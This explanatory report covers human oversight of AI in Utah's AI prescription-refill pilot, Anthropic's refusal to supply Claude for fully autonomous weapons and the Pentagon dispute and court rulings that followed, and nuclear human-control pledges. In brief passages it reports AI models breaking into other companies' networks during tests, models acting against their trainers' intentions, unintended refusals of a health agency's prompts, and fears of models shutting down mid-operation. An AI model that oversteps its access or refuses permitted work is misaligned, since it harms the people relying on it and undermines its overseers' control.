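2. The AI matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
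3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue lab tests.
4. It either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, or refers the case to a doctor.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it can renew only the roughly 190 drugs on an agreed list. Even without a doctor's review, the system would therefore not reach PHTI's level 4, at which AI starts and adjusts prescriptions.

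Human review is supposed to shrink over three phases. A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterward, according to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that Doctronic will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase. Both describe a later stage with less review than the first phase, and in either version the patient could have the drug before a doctor looked at the decision.

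In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the request unnecessary, so at least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who considered 31 percent of these referrals overcautious.

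These figures are encouraging but weak. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. A renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor approved it, which can only raise the score. The reviewers were judging recommendations the AI had already made, from information it had gathered, and automation bias appears under these conditions. A 91 percent agreement rate could mean that the AI is nearly always right or that doctors nearly always go along with it. The American College of Physicians told the state's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Utah could learn more by having doctors decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer, or by planting errors. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

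About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. An outside team hired to attack the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were approving every prescription at the time, so we can't infer much from the lack of incidents about how the AI would perform without them.

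The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial from the news. In an April letter, it called for the trial's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that the trial's drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, but the trial is designed to remove that safeguard.

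The state did not suspend the program, but it has since formed a working group with the board and removed at least one drug from the list. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who doesn't oppose AI prescribing, objected that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The company's main study compared diagnoses in 500 telehealth visits, which is a different task from refilling prescriptions. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that once a state has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny.

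Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase. The company told Perrone in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but it is unclear whether it has. The slow start may be due to caution by the state or a shortage of patients, since the first phase doesn't end until it reaches 250 patients.

### Executives who expect to remove the human step

Utah has weakened hospitals' legal reason for not letting AI order or treat. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Utah asked its medical board to help assess about 40 proposals for further trials, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the board. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz wants AI to also order routine tests and analyze the results, so that each doctor can manage thousands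 more patients. If the trial succeeds, patients whose hospital forbids automatic renewals could get them from a company like Doctronic instead.

Some hospital executives already treat the human step as temporary. Deepti Pandita, chief AI officer at UCI Health in California, told Qventus that governance now keeps a human in the loop but may not in the future. In the same survey, 94 percent of respondents said that delays in putting AI to work would leave them at a competitive disadvantage. That figure covers AI of every kind, including scheduling software, so it isn't evidence that hospitals feel pressed to let AI prescribe. Zane's "for now" is more telling, because Zane is responsible for innovation at a hospital system that currently refuses to do so.

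Others expect the limit to last. James Blum, chief health information officer at University of Iowa Health Care, told Wicklund that everyone agrees humans will always be needed in the loop, though he conceded that hospitals haven't worked out what that means. Zafar Chaudry of Seattle Children's Hospital doubts that AI should replace people in talking to patients, partly because of cost. He can connect a patient to a clinician within 70 seconds, and the clinician solves the problem 90 percent of the time. He calculated that this costs less than building an AI tool.

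## Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons

Unlike UCHealth and CommonSpirit, which restrict AI systems they run themselves, Anthropic tried to restrict what a customer could do with its AI. In February 2026 it refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and other AI companies signed contracts with looser terms.

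The military itself would have connected Claude to a weapon, so Anthropic withheld permission rather than a tool. The refusal still meets the three conditions for an abstention. Anthropic could lawfully have agreed. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the defense secretary that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic also published its decision and reasons.

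### From contract to ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts that neither side contested. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Intercept, using documents it obtained through a lawsuit, reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts with the same maximum value that month.

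Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for the military to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but the policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see how the department used the model. The department did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

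In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

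Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

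Amodei refused on February 26. Anthropic said the department's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, Fortune (2026) reported. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

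He signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, but they did not reach a deal.

### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not argue that machines should never decide to kill. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy, and thought that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

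His other reason was that the necessary safeguards for these weapons don't exist yet. He argued that without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. Anthropic offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department did not accept.

The refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons was therefore conditional, and Anthropic could change its answer if its models improved and the guardrails existed. A better model would not remove Amodei's objection to domestic mass surveillance, which he considered incompatible with democratic values. Amodei did not name an error rate or a test that would be good enough for weapons, which left the company to decide when the condition had been met. Anthropic also told the court that giving up limits it considered essential would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded,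 so it might not drop the weapons limit as soon as a model did well in trials.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its judgment about reliability on its own training and testing of Claude. Language models sometimes act against the intentions of the people who trained them, which is more dangerous when they have little supervision. In summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Those incidents are evidence that a model can pursue a task recklessly, outside the limits its developers had in mind, but they don't show how often it would misidentify a target or whether a tired soldier would do better.

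### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or conducting mass domestic surveillance, but needed AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful purposes were acceptable.

An elected government answers to voters and courts for its use of force, while a software company does not. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argued that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. The institute added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or place conditions on it creates an operational risk, even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage anything. A commander using a system built from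 several companies' models might also have to know which missions each company allowed.

Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was free to choose another contractor. The two sides still disagreed about whether declining to sell a product for one purpose amounts to making a military decision. They were arguing about what the military might want later. If the Pentagon really had no plans for autonomous weapons, the clause hardly restricted it in 2026, and Anthropic would have given up equally little by deleting it.

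The Pentagon's practical argument was that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Michael cited two episodes. At a meeting in December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would have no time to call. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the department before the designation that the company did not object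 to that use.

The technical evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went against the most alarming version of this argument. Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down. The usage policy was only a promise in a contract, so nothing in the software would switch off if an officer broke it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it.

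In court, the government's lawyers shifted to future models, arguing that Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to follow the company's moral views and that the department might not notice. Anthropic could do this, but so could any company that trains a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI. Deleting the weapons clause wouldn't have removed the risk, since a company that agreed to drop it could still train its models as it liked.

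The Pentagon could still reasonably think that a company that had declared its objection to a use was more likely to build a model that refuses it. Unintended refusals do happen. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

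### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reportedly finalized its agreement on February 27, the day Trump ordered agencies to abandon Claude. It published parts of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which prohibits using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons.

The contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't stop the department from using the system to direct it. The main rule is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it.

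OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. In the published excerpt, though, the date appears with the directive in a sentence about testing, and the sentence that restricts autonomous weapons has no date.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical arrangements. The department can access the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the military. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the contract does not provide for. That is probably right for a drone that has to keep flying when the enemy jams its signals, but a weapon with a reliable connection might be able to take instructions from a data center.

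OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the safeguards were "safety theater". Both were partly right, because Anthropic had a flat prohibition that it couldn't enforce or even monitor, while OpenAI can detect and block some misuse but has a contract that prohibits much less. If the Pentagon's main fear was a supplier interrupting an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's, because OpenAI keeps control of software between the soldier and the model.

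Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the arrangement works. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI contract it released to The Intercept. Two other documents indicated that the department had asked OpenAI to minimize refusals. OpenAI and the department said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

Google followed in late April with a contract that allows "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full terms are classified and that the reported wording comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, the parties agree that the government "should not" use the system for mass surveillance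 at home, or for autonomous weapons and the selection of their targets "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

| | Anthropic's policy before the dispute | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
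|---|---|---|---|
| Use in autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Control of safeguards after installation | Anthropic had none | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google changes them if the government asks |
| Evidence for the terms | Court record | Excerpts that OpenAI published | An anonymous source |

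Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026). He described the restrictions as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 of its employees had signed a letter urging the chief executive to refuse such an arrangement, The Next Web reported.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the morning announcement named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and that the Pentagon added Oracle hours later. Accounts therefore differ on whether there were seven companies or eight. Some of the companies were still settling the details. The terms permit "lawful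 operational use", but the department has not published the contracts. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight had identical terms and whether any had received an offer that Anthropic had not. She also asked why the list included Reflection, a startup that had not yet released a model to the public.

The Pentagon responded to the refusal by making sure that another one would matter less. On the day of the announcement, Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that one partner hadn't wanted to work with the department on its terms.

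### Google's pledge against weapons work

Google made a broader promise than Anthropic's in 2018. After employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, the company pledged not to pursue weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". The pledge had no exception for weapons that proved reliable. Google removed it in 2025, a year after OpenAI dropped its own ban on "military and warfare" uses.

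Even the old wording might not have ruled out the 2026 contract, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general model like Gemini. Google still turns down some weapons work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. The company seems to have replaced a public rule with case-by-case decisions, which are harder for outsiders to hold it to.

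### What "appropriate human oversight" forbids

Suppose an officer commands twenty armed drones. In one arrangement, a drone finds a target and waits for the officer to approve the attack. In another, the drones attack on their own while the officer watches a screen and can call them off. In a third, the officer launches them toward an area, loses contact and learns the result afterward.

Anthropic's limit clearly allowed the drones that wait for approval and ruled out the ones that fly off alone. It was less clear whether the limit covered the drones with a supervisor, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and an officer with a stop button is still involved, at least in principle. A military that wants speed is likely to choose this arrangement, so the limit was unclear where it might have mattered most.

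Google's reported wording permits any of the three with "appropriate" oversight, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate because Google has no veto. The clause is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it mentions target selection, which comes before the attack itself. But it only requires oversight of that step. Warren asked Hegseth how the department determines what level of human judgment is appropriate. Both Google's clause and the department's own directive depend on that determination.

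Requiring "human responsibility", a common phrase in debates about such weapons, would forbid even less. The officer who launched the drones and lost contact is still responsible for what they did. Responsibility determines whom to blame after a wrongful killing and might make officers more careful, but it doesn't give anyone the means to stop the killing.

A time limit would be a more exact standard, and an inspector could measure it. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule". The group argues that an operator with less than a few seconds to think can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. Judging from the experiments on doctors, a time limit would not be enough by itself, because the doctors had far longer than five seconds and still accepted many wrong suggestions.

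### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts on March 9. The outcomes conflict.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law behind the designation concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the designation was arbitrary. She also held that the government had denied the company a fair hearing and unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism.

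Lin relied heavily on how officials had behaved. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he declared Anthropic a threat. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. By April the government was discussing uses for Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin thought nobody who feared sabotage would do these things. She did not question the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude and choose another vendor.

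The other designation rested on a 2018 law on supply chain security. Congress assigned challenges under that law to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The court declined in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. In an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the law as covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In their reading, the law did not require bad intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

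The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber". In the majority's view, Hegseth did not have to examine every use of Claude by every contractor and could make "a clean break". The judges also took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

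Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that "manipulate" covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and becoming a national security threat.

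The courts also disagreed about why the government had punished Anthropic. Lin concluded that it was for Anthropic's public criticism, which would mean that a company might safely refuse the same terms in private. The D.C. Circuit found that the department acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. That finding is worse for any supplier considering a similar refusal, since it makes the refusal alone reason enough for the penalty.

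On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations get. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

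### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic risked far more than the $200 million contract. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

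These are a litigant's own estimates, and the forecast depended on every measure staying in force. Lin's orders blocked the broadest ones, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic at all. After the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and Anthropic could still serve other agencies, according to MeriTalk. The D.C. Circuit described the harm that month as a "relatively contained risk" to one company. Anthropic says it has in fact lost billions of dollars in business. Whatever the true figure, most of the damage came from the government's retaliation rather than the lost contract, so a company that expected only to lose a customer would have badly underestimated its losses.

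Anthropic's technical advantage probably made the ban less damaging. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos despite the ban, and senior White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss working together on the model. A supplier whose product the government could easily replace would have had less protection.

Anthropic has kept to its refusal, and in its October petition it still maintained that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare. There is little evidence that the refusal has affected the military. The Pentagon had denied any plan to put Claude in such weapons, and Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two limits had not held back the armed forces' use of the company's models.

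Autonomous weapons also do not need a large language model, and Anthropic's refusal did nothing to stop those built without one. The Intercept reported that in August *The New York Times* described fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software that runs on Nvidia chips.

Claude kept its advisory role in combat. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran after Hegseth's ban, including for "target identification". Anthropic's limits allowed this as long as people decided whether to strike. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A model that suggests a wrong target to a hurried officer can contribute to the same deaths as one that fires by itself, and Anthropic had no way to see whether officers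 checked Claude's suggestions.

The dispute may have influenced what other companies were willing to say publicly. OpenAI published contract language, asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer, and opposed the designation of Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But none of the companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon is known to have obtained the flat prohibition on autonomous weapons that Anthropic lost its place as a supplier for defending.

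## Armed forces: human control of nuclear launch, growing autonomy in other weapons

Two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Trump administration itself pledged to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when the president decides to use nuclear weapons. It made the pledge in a report for the May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. On June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its main rule on autonomy in weapons, in a memorandum meant to speed up the military's use of AI. Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch puts the armed forces at little military disadvantage, whereas waiting for a person to approve every drone strike could lose them a battle.

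### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The list includes no statement from Israel or North Korea.

Using a nuclear weapon takes several steps. Staff watch for an attack and assess it, planners prepare options, a leader decides, and crews carry out the order. The main commitments differ in how many of these steps must involve a person.

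| Date | Who | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defense act for 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
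| February 2026 | India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | Russia | No particular step; human judgment must "play a decisive role" |
| May 2026 | United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

The 2022 paper has the broadest scope, because the actions that inform a decision include working out whether an attack is under way. The three allies described this as long-standing policy but did not mention AI, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

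Biden and Xi's statement is nonbinding and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is the only commitment in the table that two rivals made together. Section 1638 is part of a statute, but in it Congress only declared a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's orders. As worded, that principle does not cover the information on which the president acts.

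The American pledge of 2026 closely follows one in the Biden administration's October 2022 review of nuclear policy. The new text drops the words "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases", but these changes may be only editorial. The next administration kept the pledge even though it was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Russia made a weaker commitment, because a person can play a decisive role in a process without controlling every step. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that weapons must be under human control and that people must take "the ultimate responsibility". As with armed drones, requiring human responsibility adds little to requiring human control.

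The State Department first launched its declaration on military AI in 2023. An early draft called for human control over nuclear decisions, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### AI in warning and advice

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports, with high confidence, that missiles are on their way. Another system ranks the possible responses. The president, who has only a few minutes to decide, chooses the first option, and officers transmit the order. This sequence satisfies the Biden-Xi statement and section 1638 because a person made the decision and people carried it out. It may even satisfy the 2022 paper if an analyst approved the AI's report before the president saw it.

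Shanahan worries more about this kind of influence than about automated launch, which he considers well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. He thinks AI could give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An error in one model could pass through several others before it reached anyone able to recognize it.

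AI can influence nuclear planning from outside the nuclear system. An intelligence officer might use a language model to summarize reports on a foreign army, and another officer might later use that summary in an assessment that shapes nuclear planning. By then, nobody may remember that a model wrote it. Shanahan wants leaders to require staff to disclose explicitly any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns about agents, because enforcing a list of prohibited actions is harder than directing an agent toward a task.

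In experiments, doctors accepted many faulty AI diagnoses, and a president would have far less time to notice bad advice during a missile attack than those doctors had.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Six months later the head of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). The testimony refers to analyzing large streams of data, which need not include missile warning. Still, the command was quickly adopting AI in an area the pledges don't restrict.

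The nuclear powers have not agreed on what their promises of human control mean in practice. They have no shared definitions and no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major powers about how to apply or enforce the principle. Russia objects even to terms such as "meaningful human control", arguing that international law does not define them. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that AI never initiates a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would at least help other governments know what to ask about.

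The pledges also do not provide for verification. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, observes that states can count one another's missile launchers from a distance. Satellite images cannot show them the software in a command center. He proposes keeping the algorithms that help with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and barring AI from selecting nuclear targets. Physical separation is a more definite requirement than a human in the loop, and inspectors could check for it if a state admitted them.

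### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closer to automatic launch than any other state on the public record. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they could order retaliation, and its engineers built a system called Perimeter to make sure that somebody still could. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in the history *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it. By that account it operated in stages:

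1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on and so gave conditional permission to launch.
2. Sensors monitored Soviet territory for the light, ground shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, the decision passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
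5. Those officers could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the transmission of the order, but it left a human in the loop between the two. Hoffman also reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, with no officers in the bunker, and decided against it. If so, the Soviet government declined to automate the launch decision even though it had an unusually strong motive to do so and much of the necessary machinery.

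Perimeter's existence is well established. The American researcher Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in service. The account of the bunker crew is less certain because it depends on former insiders, who have disagreed about how automatic the system could be. Outsiders cannot know whether the officers would have used any judgment or simply followed a checklist. There is no good public evidence that Russia has a machine that would launch its missiles with nobody involved, as is popularly claimed, or that it has added modern AI to Perimeter.

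Yarynich defended the system as a source of restraint. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning looked doubtful, because they would not lose the chance to respond if it was real. This is a reasonable argument for guaranteeing retaliation, but it doesn't require removing the officers.

### Why human control of launch costs little

Automating the launch decision might let a state fire its missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them, and retaliate even if its leaders were dead. But a state can get most of both benefits without automation. Submarines are hard to find, so a country that keeps missiles on them need not respond within minutes. A government can also give officers authority in advance to retaliate if its leaders are killed. From 1961 to 1990, the US Air Force always had a plane in the air with a general aboard who could direct nuclear forces if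 the command posts on the ground were destroyed.

Automating nuclear launch risks a war that nobody intended. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only a handful of missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning. An automatic system that acted on the satellite data alone could have started a war. Shanahan adds that even the belief that a rival was reducing human oversight of its nuclear decisions could be destabilizing.

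Competition gives countries little reason to abandon human control of nuclear launch. If Russia automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger, but doing the same would not make it safer. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep the decision, since a president who handed it to software would give up one of the greatest powers of the office.

Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch could become more of a disadvantage. Shanahan describes a future in which AI continuously tracks mobile launchers and submarines that are now hard to find. A state that expected to lose those weapons in a first strike would be under pressure to fire sooner, which would make a faster launch procedure more attractive. A country with few missiles and a nearby enemy could reach that point before the United States or Russia. The pledges have held so far under conditions that make them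 easy to keep, so they are little evidence of whether armed forces would accept a limit that put them at a disadvantage.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the main Pentagon rule behind the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, dates from 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains how the directive divides weapons by what the operator does:

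| Category | Who selects the target | Role of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who may choose one target or a specific group | Selects before the weapon attacks |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watches and can stop it |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Need not intervene after activating it |

The directive does not ban any of these categories. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this extra review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they target objects such as incoming missiles rather than people. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

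"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how the military uses a weapon. This is partly reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than a drone searching for soldiers in a town. But an officer could activate a weapon that chooses its own targets hours later and still meet the standard, if the department considers the officer's judgment at activation sufficient.

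Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report that the country has deployed one. The Pentagon has not said so directly. Even if this reading is correct, the Pentagon could still approve such a weapon at short notice.

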